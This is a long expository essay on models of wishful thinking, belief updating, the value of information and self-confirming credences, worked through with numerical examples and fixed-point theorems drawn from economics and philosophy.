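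Taking logarithms and dividing by θ does not change which act ranks highest. She therefore chooses exactly as someone with accurate credences and the utility function exp(θu) would. This function curves upwards, so good outcomes count for more than they would under u. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, prove the equivalence for a very general range of acts and states, and conclude that wishful thinking makes an agent less averse to risk.

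Augias and Barreto apply their model of wishful thinking to preventive medicine. Suppose a person's risk of infection is either 0.1 or 0.9, and infection would lower his utility by 2. A treatment lowers his utility by 0.5 but cuts his risk by 80%. Without wishful thinking, he should accept the treatment if his credence that his risk is high exceeds about 0.27. If he tilts his credences with θ = 2, he accepts it only if the evidence supports a credence above about 0.69, so a health agency would need much stronger evidence to persuade him. If the evidence supports 0.6, he refuses the treatment and his credence that his risk is high is only about 0.06.

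The other two models give different answers for the gamble. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent would take it and believe she was certain to win, because no later decision depends on her credence. The equally weighted average of her anticipated utility of 1 and the true expected utility of 0.45 is 0.725. By the same calculation, she would prefer the gamble to the sure thing at any chance of success above zero. Brunnermeier and Parker mention that one could add a penalty for large distortions, which would prevent such extreme results.

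In Mayraz's model, only the interests the agent already has affect her credences. If she has no stake in the gamble, her credence is 0.45 and she takes the sure 0.5. If she already owns the gamble, her credence is 0.69 and she refuses to exchange it for the sure 0.5. Her choice therefore depends on the order in which she receives the offers.

Investments can grow for the same reason. Mayraz considers an investor whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth and who can bet on an asset that either doubles her stake or loses it. If the chance of success is 0.6, she first invests 20% of her wealth. With ψ = 1, holding that stake raises her credence in success to about 0.69, so she increases her investment to 38%.

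### Planning by assuming success

Researchers in robotics and machine learning use the exponential tilt in a planning method called control as inference. The method defines a hypothetical event called "success", which is more likely after better outcomes. It then calculates how probable each action is, given that success occurred. This turns choosing an action into updating on evidence.

In the gamble example, let the probability of success after an outcome with utility u be exp(u − 1). This is 1 after a win, about 0.61 after the sure thing and about 0.37 after a loss. If the planner is initially equally likely to choose either option, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.52 that it chose the gamble, given success. If it did choose the gamble and success followed, the probability that the gamble won is about 0.69.

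The second number correctly answers the planner's question, since 69% of successful gambles are wins. It is still the wrong number for choosing an action, because the planner can choose whether to gamble but not whether to win. Conditioning on success treats both as if the planner could arrange them to bring about success, so the planner overestimates its chance of winning.

Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference describes the usual correction. The planner keeps the chances of the world fixed and adjusts only the probabilities of its own actions. It weights each action by exp(expected utility), using the true chances, instead of by the expected value of exp(utility). The gamble now has a weight of exp(0.45) and the sure thing has a weight of exp(0.5), so the probability of gambling falls to about 0.49. The planner still chooses partly at random, but it slightly favours the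 better option and has an accurate credence of 0.45 that the gamble would win. The correction makes no difference when each action has only one possible outcome.

### Changing the cost function

The exponential formula in Caplin and Leahy's model depends on their choice of the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the cost function. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) studies a wider class of cost functions and finds that the agent still shifts credence towards better states, by an amount that depends on the cost function.

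An alternative penalty is δ times the sum of (q(s) − μ(s))²/μ(s). If the distortion is not too large, an act is then worth its expected utility plus its variance divided by 4δ, so between acts with equal expected utility the agent prefers the one with more variable outcomes. With δ = 0.5, her credence in winning the gamble is about 0.70, almost the same as before. But if the prize rises from 1 to 3, she becomes certain of winning, whereas under the Kullback–Leibler penalty with θ = 1 her credence is about 0.94. Some other penalties allow her positive credence in an impossible state if it is the best one.

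In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, Burgh and Melo (2025) consider an agent who can multiply the probability of any state by up to 1/(1 − α) without penalty, but cannot go any further. She therefore moves as much credence as she can to the best states. If α is 0.5 and there are ten equally likely states, she has a credence of 0.2 in each of the best five and zero in the others, so she values an act at its average value across those five.

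For the gamble, this gives her a credence of 0.9 in winning. She would have the same credence if the prize were tiny, because under the threshold cost her credences depend on which outcomes are better, not on how much better they are. Under the exponential tilt, a tiny prize would barely change her credence.

An economist can therefore predict the direction of the bias more reliably than its size. To predict that a patient's credence will be 0.8 and not 0.7, the economist needs to know both the right cost function and how much the patient wants good news. None of these papers derives the cost from how memory or attention works.

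### Tilted credences or a taste for risk

The economist Ran Spiegler criticized Brunnermeier and Parker's model in a 2008 essay on revealed preference, the approach that judges a theory of behaviour by the choices it implies. One difficulty is that adding an option the agent doesn't want can change her choice between the others. The following made-up utilities show how:

| | Good state (0.5) | Bad state (0.5) |
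|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Risky | 1 | 0 |
| Reckless | 2 | −4 |

If only Safe and Risky are available, the agent does best to be certain of the good state and choose Risky. Her anticipation of 1 and the true expected utility of 0.5 average to 0.75, more than the 0.7 she gets from Safe. But if Reckless is also available, certainty would lead her to choose it, and its average is only 0.5. To stick with Risky, she needs a credence of at most 0.8, which reduces Risky's average to at most 0.65, so she now does best with Safe.

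This makes some sense, since optimism is more dangerous when reckless options are available. But it also makes the model harder to test, because an observer has to know every option the agent considered. In Caplin and Leahy's model, the agent values each act separately, so an option she rejects cannot affect her choice between the others.

The models also differ on whether the patient would rather wait for his result. Suppose he has nothing to decide, and good news is worth 1 and bad news 0. In Caplin and Leahy's model with θ = 1, waiting is worth about 0.71 to him and finding out immediately is worth 0.6 on average, so he prefers to wait. Brunnermeier and Parker say that their agents can be better off without information but would not choose to delay it, because they believe their own credences are correct. Their model therefore does not easily explain why someone would leave an envelope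 from the hospital unopened.

Caplin and Leahy's agent is harder to distinguish from someone with accurate credences and a taste for risk, because the two make the same choices. Caplin and Leahy therefore suggest combining data on choices with data on beliefs. The obvious way to collect data on beliefs is to ask the owner of the gamble for her credence in winning and pay her a small amount according to a strictly proper scoring rule.

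This does not work if she cares about the payment in the same way as the prize. Her report is then another choice, and an agent with tilted credences makes the same choices as an agent with accurate credences and the utility function exp(u). The first agent reports 0.69. The second values a small extra payment about 2.7 times as much if she wins as if she loses, so she cares more about scoring well in the winning state, and her best report is also 0.69.

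A better test is to ask her to advise a stranger who is considering the same gamble, when she gains nothing from what he does. Assuming she wants to be honest, she will tell him that the chance is 0.45 if her credences are accurate, however much she enjoys risk herself, and 0.69 if they are tilted.

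## Updating on new evidence

When an agent with tilted credences learns something new, she can keep the tilt she applied at the start and update on the evidence, recalculate the tilt from a record of the evidence, or apply the tilt again to her current credence. Repeating the tilt can make her nearly certain of something that all her evidence counts against.

Suppose a patient's evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in good news from her scan, or odds of 1 to 4. Her tilt multiplies the odds of good news by e, about 2.72. While she waits, she gets results from smaller tests. Each result has a 2/3 chance of being discouraging if the scan shows bad news and a 1/3 chance if it shows good news, so a discouraging result halves the odds of good news and an encouraging one doubles them. She also gets letters about parking, which are not evidence about the scan.

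### Tilting once

A single tilt raises the patient's odds from 0.25 to about 0.68, a credence of about 0.40. If she then conditionalizes on a discouraging result, her credence falls to 0.25, when the evidence supports 0.11. The tilt multiplies her odds by e and each discouraging result halves them, so the tilt offsets about 1.4 discouraging results. She will always need that many more than an agent with no tilt to reach the same credence, but enough evidence will still change her mind.

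Brunnermeier and Parker's agent updates in this way, so she can't predict which way her next piece of evidence will move her. With a credence of 0.40, the patient thinks the next test has a 53% chance of being discouraging, which would lower her credence to 0.25, and a 47% chance of being encouraging, which would raise it to 0.58. The probability-weighted average of these is 0.40, her current credence.

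Her updating can still look odd from outside. Mayraz imagines a manager whose company is attempting a merger. The merger may or may not succeed, and it may or may not matter for his promotion. On the evidence, these two questions are independent and each is an even chance. His payoff is 1 if the merger matters and succeeds, −1 if it matters and fails, and 0 if it doesn't matter. If his tilt doubles the odds for each unit of payoff, his credences are:

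| | Matters | Doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Fails | 1/9 | 2/9 |

His credence that the merger will succeed is 2/3. If he learns that the merger matters for his promotion, that credence rises to 4/5, although this is no evidence of success. If he learns instead that the merger has failed, his credence that it mattered falls from 5/9 to 1/3. He follows Bayes' rule both times. The tilt has linked two unrelated questions because he cares about them in combination.

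### Keeping a record

An agent can also keep a record of her evidence-based credence, update that, and tilt the result whenever she needs a tilted credence. After one discouraging result, the patient's recorded odds are 0.125, and multiplying them by e gives 0.34, or a credence of 0.25. This is the same as before, because the order in which the odds are multiplied by e and 1/2 doesn't matter. Mayraz shows that the two methods always agree as long as the agent's interests stay the same.

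They differ when her interests change. In another of Mayraz's examples, a lottery assigns a child to one of two schools. The parents want their child to go to the better school, but before the lottery they have no reason to hope that school A is the better one. Once their child has a place at A, they have an interest in A being better, and optimistic parents start to think more highly of it.

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 that school A is better, and the tilt is again e. Parents who keep a record go from 0.2 before the lottery to 0.40 after it places their child at A. If the child later moves to school B, they drop to 0.08, although they have learned nothing about the quality of either school. Parents who had fixed their credences while their child was at A would still be at 0.40 after the move, even though that belief was no longer pleasant to hold.

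Neither result is attractive. The parents who keep a record are at least no more biased than their present interests make them. But if they know their interests are about to change, they can predict how their credences will change, and a bookmaker could exploit this to guarantee a profit from them.

News can also change interests directly. Rigoli describes Tom, who is mildly sceptical about climate change and hates Jane. When Jane argues that climate change is a serious threat, Tom doesn't trust her enough to count this as evidence, but agreeing with her would now be unpleasant, so he becomes more sceptical. In Rigoli's model, one conversation can affect both the evidence and the values. Conditionalizing on an argument Tom thinks worthless could not explain why he moves away from its conclusion.

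### Tilting after every observation

Now suppose the patient keeps no record. She starts with a credence of 0.2 in good news. Each time a letter arrives, she updates on it and then tilts the result, which multiplies her odds by e. After five letters about parking, her odds have risen from 0.25 to about 37, and her credence is about 0.97.

Her odds still rise after discouraging results. Each such result halves them, and the tilt then multiplies them by e, so they grow by a factor of e/2, or about 1.36.

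| Discouraging results | Credence the evidence supports | Tilted once, or from a record | Tilted after every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.84 |

Her credence also depends on whether the evidence arrives all at once or in parts. If all five discouraging results came in one envelope, she would tilt once and end with a credence of 0.02. If they came on five different days, she would end with a credence of 0.54. This is hard to defend, since the evidence is the same in both cases.

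She can also foresee the problem. When her credence is 0.40, a discouraging result would raise it to 0.48 and an encouraging one would raise it to 0.79, so she will be more hopeful whatever the test shows.

Strong evidence can still lower her credence. A result does so if it divides the odds by more than e, and a verdict like that of the walker's neighbour, which changed the odds by a factor of 19, would easily be enough. Over a long series of tests, the outcome depends on the average change in the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the scan shows bad news, and each test is right with probability r whether the news is good or bad. Each test then lowers this logarithm by an average of (2r − 1) ln(r/(1 − r)), while the tilt adds 1. Her credence in good news falls in the long run only if r is above about 0.82. The patient's tests are right 2/3 of the time, so the more of them she has, the surer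 she becomes of good news, even though the scan shows bad news.

Caplin and Leahy offer a model of this kind as an alternative to the one in the previous section. The agent incurs a mental penalty for misreading each new signal, rather than for having a credence far from the evidence. She exaggerates how likely the signal was in states she likes, understates how likely it was in states she dislikes, and then applies Bayes' rule to the misread signal. Unlike the patient's constant factor of e, the distortion varies in size, and it shrinks to almost nothing once she is nearly sure that she is in a state she likes. But Caplin and Leahy accept that her credences may drift further from reality over time if her interests stay the same.

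Caplin and Leahy also see advantages in the model. It can explain polarization, where two people see the same ambiguous evidence and become more convinced of opposite views. After five letters about parking, the patient's credence in good news rose from 0.2 to 0.97. Someone with the same constant tilt who wanted bad news would fall from 0.2 to less than 0.002. Agents who tilt from a record can't polarize this way if their interests are stable, because news that raises one person's credence raises everyone's. Caplin and Leahy suggest that people may misread signals from day to day but occasionally take stock and return to a credence closer to what the full evidence supports. The patient would then climb to 0.97, look through her file and fall back to 0.40.

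Misreading signals does not always make people more optimistic. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) models financial analysts who like to believe that their information is precise, because they can then look forward to making accurate forecasts. Analysts who overestimate this precision overreact to good and bad news alike. But analysts also want to stay close to the average forecast, which makes them respond too little to their own information. Which effect is stronger depends on how heavily the model penalises them for distorting their beliefs.

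Using forecasts from 2007 to 2025, Banerjee and colleagues found that the same analysts underreacted when forecasting companies' earnings and overreacted when forecasting their capital spending. They argue that distorted beliefs do more harm in earnings forecasts because investors check earnings closely and soon. This explanation fits the results, but they inferred the harm from the type of forecast and did not measure it directly.

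### A proposition that rewards belief

An agent without a record can also get stuck. Let A be the proposition that anyone with a credence of at least 0.9 in A will receive a great reward, whatever else she does. Believing A doesn't make it true, because belief can't create the reward if there isn't one.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in A and can change her credences without evidence. The reward is worth 100 to her, and a credence of 0.9 would lose her 10 through worse decisions. By her present credence, moving to 0.9 is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so she moves. She would do the same from any starting credence above 0.1.

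She then finds evidence against A that halves her odds from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, a credence of about 0.82. Judged by that credence, returning to 0.9 is worth about 72, so she returns. The same happens with each further piece of evidence of that strength, however many she finds. She would stop returning only if a single piece of evidence took her odds from 9 to 1 to less than 1 to 9, which means dividing them by more than 81.

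If she had kept a record of her evidence-based odds, she would soon have given up her credence of 0.9 in A. Those odds started at 1 to 1, and four pieces of evidence would have reduced them to 1 to 16, a credence of about 0.06. At that point, the harm of holding a credence of 0.9 would have outweighed the benefit. The record would not have stopped her from accepting the offer at the start, when her evidence-based credence was 0.5, but it would have let the evidence against A add up.

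The size of the reward also matters. If it were worth a million, then even with a record she wouldn't give up the belief until her evidence-based credence fell below 0.00001. Rigoli considers someone who expects a billion dollars for believing that Putin is the president of the United States. He avoids the conclusion that she would believe it by assuming that the value of any payoff has an upper limit, so a larger promised reward can't make up for a claim being very improbable. If the cost of belief were still 10, a limit of 100 would protect the agent above from believing any such proposition that she considered less than 10% likely, though it would not have protected her from believing A.

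### Why accuracy favours conditionalization

The patient who tilts after every letter is clearly making a mistake if she wants to be accurate. More generally, Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove in *Justifying conditionalisation* that if an agent chooses an updating plan before she knows the evidence, conditionalizing is the only plan that maximizes her expected accuracy.

The proof assumes that the agent is about to learn exactly one of a set of propositions that exclude each other and cover every possibility. It also assumes that her measure of accuracy is strictly proper, that she judges the plans by her present credences, and that the credence she adopts does not affect the facts.

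Let c(w) be her present credence in w, a complete description of how things might be. Suppose she plans to adopt credences q if she learns E, and let A(q, w) be the accuracy of q if w is true. The possibilities in which E is true contribute

Σ c(w) A(q, w) = c(E) × Σ c(w | E) A(q, w)

to her expected accuracy. The sum on the right is the expected accuracy of q according to someone who has already conditionalized on E. Because the measure is strictly proper, that person expects her own credences to do best, so the sum is highest when q is c(· | E). The same reasoning applies to each proposition she might learn. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* is about a single piece of evidence, and requires only that the agent's original credence in it was above zero.

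Starting from 0.2 and using squared error, the patient expects a penalty of about 0.148 if she conditionalizes on her next test result, 0.160 if she ignores it, and 0.184 if she updates on it and then tilts. She therefore expects to be less accurate if she updates and tilts than if she ignores the result.

The assumption about what she will learn is easy to overlook. If the hospital posts only encouraging results, then getting no letter on the day of a test is also evidence, and should halve her odds. If she updated only on the letters that arrived, she would become steadily more hopeful even without any tilt.

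The theorem doesn't count against tilting once, because an agent who starts at 0.40 expects to be most accurate if she conditionalizes from 0.40. It also doesn't apply to an agent who values comfort, since comfort makes her measure improper. By the earlier calculation, a patient who gets 0.2 in anticipatory utility from each unit of credence would plan to add 0.2 to whatever credence the evidence supported after the next test. To follow that plan, she has to keep a record of the credence the evidence supports. If she instead treats each new credence as the chance and repeats the calculation, her credence rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 without her learning anything.

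### The value of free information

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) also presents an argument by Brown that judges updating rules by the acts they lead to. For each piece of evidence, an agent who conditionalizes chooses the act that is best by her original credences, given that evidence, so no other rule can do better by those credences. Other rules sometimes do equally well, because a small error in a credence may not change which act she chooses.

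The statistician I. J. Good used similar reasoning in 1967 to show that free information never lowers expected utility. Whatever the agent learns, she can still do what she would have done without it. She does something else only if she now expects it to be at least as good. Averaged over everything she might learn, her expected utility therefore can't fall, and it rises if some of the possible evidence would make her strictly prefer a different act.

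For example, the walker leaves the mushroom if she has no advice, which has a utility of −1. If she asks her neighbour, there is a 0.77 chance that he will call it a paddy straw, in which case she will eat it, with an expected utility of about −0.31. If he doesn't, she will leave it. Her expected utility from asking is about −0.47, so his opinion is worth 0.53 to her.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent will conditionalize and then choose the best act, and the benefit is an expected value calculated with her own credences. A tilted agent may therefore welcome information that harms her. Suppose the patient can pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if her scan shows good news. With a credence of 0.40 in good news, she rightly doesn't buy it. After an encouraging test result, her credence would be 0.58 and she would buy the ticket, although the evidence would support a credence of only 0.33.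 She expects to gain about 0.04 from a free test, but on the evidence the expected result is a loss of about 0.07.

The theorem also assumes that her utility depends only on what she does and what the facts are. Anticipatory utility violates this assumption even for an agent with accurate credences. Suppose the patient has a credence of 0.2 in good news and sleeps well if her credence is at least 0.1. A week of good sleep is worth 1 to her. If the hospital offers to tell her the result now, free of charge, accepting lowers her expected utility by 0.8, because she would give up a certain 1 for a 0.2 chance of 1.

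She can still do everything she could have done without the result, but she gets less utility from it because she no longer has the hope that let her sleep. Knowing early might also let her make arrangements. If these are worth b to her when the news is bad, they add 0.8b to the value of finding out, so she should refuse to hear the result only if b is less than 1.

Caring about the future doesn't always make ignorance attractive. If the patient needed a credence of 0.5 to sleep, she would be awake all week without the result and would gain 0.2 on average from hearing it. If her comfort rose in proportion to her credence, hearing the result would make no difference on average, because the average of her possible future credences is the one she has now. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinkers prefer to wait because uncertainty leaves them room to tilt their beliefs. Caplin and Leahy suggest that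 these agents might show "willful ignorance" if they could choose what to pay attention to.

An agent may also avoid information to influence what she does later. Brunnermeier and Parker mention work by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti on people whose preferences change over time. For example, a former smoker may overestimate the risk of smoking. If he now wants to stay off cigarettes but expects that an accurate figure would tempt him to start again, he has a reason not to look it up.

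### Selective memory

A person who has received bad news can still forget it. In a 2002 model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, a person's present self influences what her later self will remember. The present self wants the later self to persevere with something difficult, and worries that she will give up too easily when the time comes to make the effort.

Unlike tilting, this method raises an agent's credence less if she knows about it. Suppose the patient is starting a long course of exercises that will work only if her injury is of a certain kind. Her credence that it is of that kind is 0.2. A doctor will tell her if it isn't, and will otherwise say nothing. She forgets bad news half the time. If she doesn't know this, then whenever she remembers no bad news she will be certain that her injury is of that kind. If she does know, she will reason that there was a 0.2 chance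 of no bad news and a 0.4 chance of bad news that she has forgotten, so her credence will be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 1/3.

She will have this credence 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, she will remember what the doctor said and have a credence of zero, so her average credence is still 0.2. An agent who understands her own memory can't raise her average credence, however she arranges to forget.

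Forgetting may still be useful. Suppose her present self wants her to do the exercises if their chance of working is at least 0.15, but she will later do them only if her credence is at least 0.3. If no doctor tells her anything, her credence stays at 0.2 and she never starts. If she remembers everything, she does the exercises only when they will work, which is 20% of the time. If she forgets half of the bad news, she does them 60% of the time. Two-thirds of that effort is wasted, so her present self would rather she remembered everything, unless the exercises are also worth something when they fail to cure her, for instance because they may keep her fit.

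Selective memory is more dangerous to an agent who relies on a record and assumes it is complete. If the patient who tilts her credence once, starting from her file, also loses half of the discouraging results, the file will overstate her prospects, and she will add the tilt to a credence that is already too high. She could correct this by checking a copy that someone else keeps, but not by rereading her own.

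## Finding the credences that make themselves true

James's climber would clear the gap 9 times in 10 if confident and 4 times in 10 if doubtful. He needs to know his chance of getting across to set his credence, but that chance depends on his credence. He can avoid this circularity by treating the credence as an unknown and solving for it.

Suppose that "confident" means a credence of 1, "doubtful" means a credence of 0, and each increase in between helps him equally. If his credence is x, his chance of getting across is

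f(x) = 0.4 + 0.5x

This is his *response function*, which gives the chance that a proposition is true for each credence he might have in it. A credence of 0.5 would be too low, because the proposition would then have a 0.65 chance of being true. To find a credence that equals the chance it produces, he sets f(x) equal to x. Then x = 0.4 + 0.5x, so x is 0.8.

A credence x is *self-confirming*, or a *fixed point* of f, if f(x) = x. Ordinary beliefs fit the same scheme. The patient's chance of good news is 0.6 whatever he thinks, so f(x) is always 0.6 and his only self-confirming credence is 0.6.

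Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect the events they predict, and treat fixed points as the standard of honesty. If a forecaster publishes 0.5 and the chance then becomes 0.65, her readers cannot rely on her forecast when they make decisions. The climber would have the same problem if he used a credence of 0.5 to decide whether to jump or wait for help.

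He may also be unsure how much his confidence affects his chance. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a forecaster can average over anything else she is uncertain about. Suppose the rock is equally likely to be dry or wet, and his chance is 0.6 + 0.4x if it is dry and 0.2 + 0.6x if it is wet. The average is 0.4 + 0.5x, so the credence that makes itself true is still 0.8. He has to average the chances before solving for x. Solving first gives 1 for dry rock and 0.5 for wet, which average to 0.75, but with a credence of 0.75 his chance would be 0.775.

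### Correcting a credence repeatedly

The climber could also reach 0.8 without algebra. If he starts with a credence of 0.4, he can work out that his chance is 0.6 and adopt that as his new credence. His chance is then 0.7, and further corrections take his credence to 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on. Each correction halves his distance from 0.8, because the slope of f is 0.5.

In general, a correction multiplies a small distance from a fixed point by roughly the slope of f at that point. If the slope is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the fixed point is stable, but if the slope is above 1 or below −1, the distance grows and the fixed point is unstable. The procedure is to write down f, solve f(x) = x, and check the slope at each solution.

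In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described two cases that show how much the answer can vary. In Promotion, an employee has an insecure boss who prefers people who lack confidence, and she cannot hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Solving x = 1 − x gives 1/2, the only self-confirming credence.

The slope in Promotion is −1, which is on the borderline. An employee who starts at 0.3 finds that her chance is 0.7, moves to 0.7, finds that her chance is now 0.3, and goes back and forth forever. She can avoid this by moving only halfway each time, which takes her to 0.5 in one step.

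Smaller steps help with only some unstable fixed points. If she moves a fraction a of the way, each step multiplies her distance from a nearby fixed point by about 1 − a(1 − slope). When the slope is below 1, a small enough a brings the size of this factor below 1, and she settles. When the slope is above 1, the factor is above 1 for every a, so smaller steps only make her drift away more slowly.

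In Greaves's other case, Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. So f(x) = x, and every credence is self-confirming. The slope is 1 everywhere, so if something moves Bob from 0.5 to 0.6, he stays at 0.6. Carr discusses a handstand with the same response function in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, and argues that learning that her chance of success equals her credence gives a person no evidence either way about whether she will succeed. Because solving the equation does not help Bob choose a credence, he would need a measure of accuracy or a preference for success to choose one.

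### The bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay, using the example of an imaginary bank. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors who believe the rumour make it true by rushing to withdraw their money, because the bank cannot pay them all at once and fails.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a numerical version in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. They made up the formula as an illustration. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run is

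f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast matches the chance when the product is zero, which happens at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1, about 1.23 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.6 is unstable.

Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the chance that the last forecast produced:

| Corrections | Starting from 0.55 | Starting from 0.65 |
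|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.687 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |

The starting forecasts are 0.1 apart, and each is within about 0.012 of the chance it produces. But one leads to a bank that is probably safe and the other to a bank that will probably fail. The newspaper corrected its errors honestly in both cases, so the result depends on where it started. A forecast of exactly 0.6 would also be right, but the newspaper could not stay there using this method, because each correction would enlarge any small mistake by more than a fifth.

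The insomniac may be in a similar position. If her fixed point is stable, a small change in her expectation would not last. But she might have another self-confirming credence, at which she expects to sleep well and does.

### When a solution must exist

The graph of f is a curve inside a square, with the credence along the bottom and the chance up the side. The diagonal from bottom left to top right contains all the points where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no chance is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no chance is above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

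This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The general theorem also covers forecasts of several possible outcomes, where the forecaster has to match a list of chances. If small changes in the forecast list never make the chances jump, at least one list matches the chances it produces.

The picture also shows why the unstable forecast in the bank run lies between the stable ones. The curve starts above the diagonal and finishes below it. If it crosses cleanly each time, its crossings must alternate between downward and upward, beginning and ending with a downward one. Its slope is below 1 at a downward crossing and above 1 at an upward one. A forecaster who knew only about 0.1 and 0.9 could therefore infer that another self-confirming forecast lay between them.

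In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used Brouwer's theorem to argue that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a public forecast. If people's behaviour changes continuously with the forecast and stays within limits, some public forecast will be correct. They were replying to the claim that such reactions make it impossible to forecast human behaviour accurately in public.

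Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections in a separate paper that year. For example, suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a published forecast puts her above 50%, some of her supporters stay at home, and she loses a quarter of a point for each point above 50. If a pollster publishes 55%, she gets 53.75%, but if the pollster publishes 54%, she loses one point and gets exactly 54%.

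An electorate has a finite number of voters, so its vote share moves in small jumps, and there may be no forecast that exactly matches the result. In a large electorate these jumps can be too small to matter. Finding out how voters will react to a forecast is usually harder, and the theorem does not help the pollster do it.

### When there is only one solution

Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that f has exactly one fixed point if there is a number L below 1 such that changing the credence by any amount d changes the chance by at most Ld. There can't be two fixed points, because they would have to be exactly as far apart as their chances, and the condition makes the chances closer together than the credences.

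Under the same condition, repeated correction converges to the fixed point from any starting credence, and after n corrections the remaining distance is at most Lⁿ times the original distance. For the climber, L is 0.5, so ten corrections bring his credence within 0.001 of 0.8 wherever it starts.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for there to be only one self-confirming credence. Promotion has only one even though a change in the credence changes the chance by the same amount. In the bank run, depositors respond so strongly near 0.6 that the condition fails, and there are three self-confirming credences. There can be more than one only if the chance somewhere changes at least as much as the credence, so an agent whose belief only slightly influences its own truth does not have to choose between them.

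### When a jump removes the solution

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, changes Promotion so that the boss promotes the employee if her credence that she will get the promotion is below 1/2, and otherwise does not. Her chance of promotion is therefore 1 for every credence below 1/2 and 0 for the rest. The curve runs along the top of the square and then drops to the bottom without touching the diagonal, so she has no self-confirming credence.

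A sentence can have the same effect without any boss:

"My credence in this sentence is below 1/2."

This resembles the liar paradox, but the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction whether one calls it true or not. The sentence about credence is true if the person's credence in it is 0.3 and false if her credence is 0.8. Neither case is contradictory, but she cannot match her credence to the truth.

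A colleague who knows that the employee's credence is 0.3, however, can be certain that she will get the promotion. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism' (Guest post by Anna Mahtani)*, compares such cases to what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls epistemic blindspots. For example, "Sam has no beliefs" might be true, but Sam cannot believe it without making it false.

A related problem arises for an agent who always knows her own credences. *Paradox and Belief* (Caie 2011) considers a sentence that is true exactly if her credence in its truth is at most 0.9. Suppose this credence is 0.4. She knows this, so she is certain that it is at most 0.9. She also knows that this makes the sentence true, so her credence in its truth should be 1. If her credence is 0.95, similar reasoning shows that it should be 0. Whatever her credence is, she violates the laws of probability,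 which require equal credences in equivalent propositions. She reaches this position without any earlier mistake, since it is not irrational to know one's own credences.

A jump does not always remove the solution. In one of Carr's examples, a person's chance will be 0.5 higher or lower than whatever credence she adopts, unless she adopts 0.79, in which case the chance is 0.79. Carr denies that this means the evidence supports a credence of 0.79. That seems right about the evidence the person has before she adopts a credence. But once she has a credence of 0.79 and knows it, her evidence does support it, which would not be true of any other credence she could adopt.

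### Removing the jump

One repair is to deny that real response functions jump. Suppose the boss judges confidence imperfectly, so that the employee's chance falls steadily from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at a credence of 0.51. Between those credences, f(x) = (0.51 − x)/0.02, and the self-confirming credence is 0.5. The slope there is −50, so if she moved her credence all the way to f(x) each time, it would swing from one side of 0.5 to the other. She would settle at 0.5 only if she moved less than about 4% of the way to f(x) each time.

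Not knowing the boss's cutoff can also make her response function continuous. If she considers every cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely, her estimated chance falls steadily across that range and again equals her credence at 0.5. But the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 1/2" includes its cutoff, so there she can be unsure only of the exact value of her own credence.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that works this way. A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns credences to mathematical statements, including statements about its own credences, and improves those credences over time. For sentences of the form "my credence in this sentence is below p", its credences converge on p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) illustrates the result with a brain scanner that checks whether a person's credence in such a sentence is below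 80%. Her credence should come so close to 80% that she cannot tell what the scanner will find, and she should think it about 80% likely that the scanner will find the sentence true.

The reasoner needs this remaining uncertainty about its future credence. *Logical Induction* discusses the sentence "my future credence in this is below 0.5". If the reasoner supposes that its future credence in the sentence will be exactly 0.5, its present credence is very low, because the sentence would then be false. If it supposes only that its future credence will be extremely close to 0.5, its present credence is about 0.5.

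Another repair keeps the jump but lets the response function return a set of chances instead of one number. At 1/2, the set contains every chance from 0 to 1. This adds a vertical line to the graph from the bottom of the square to the top, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some credence belongs to the set the function returns for it, if each set is non-empty and has no gaps and the graph includes all its limit points.

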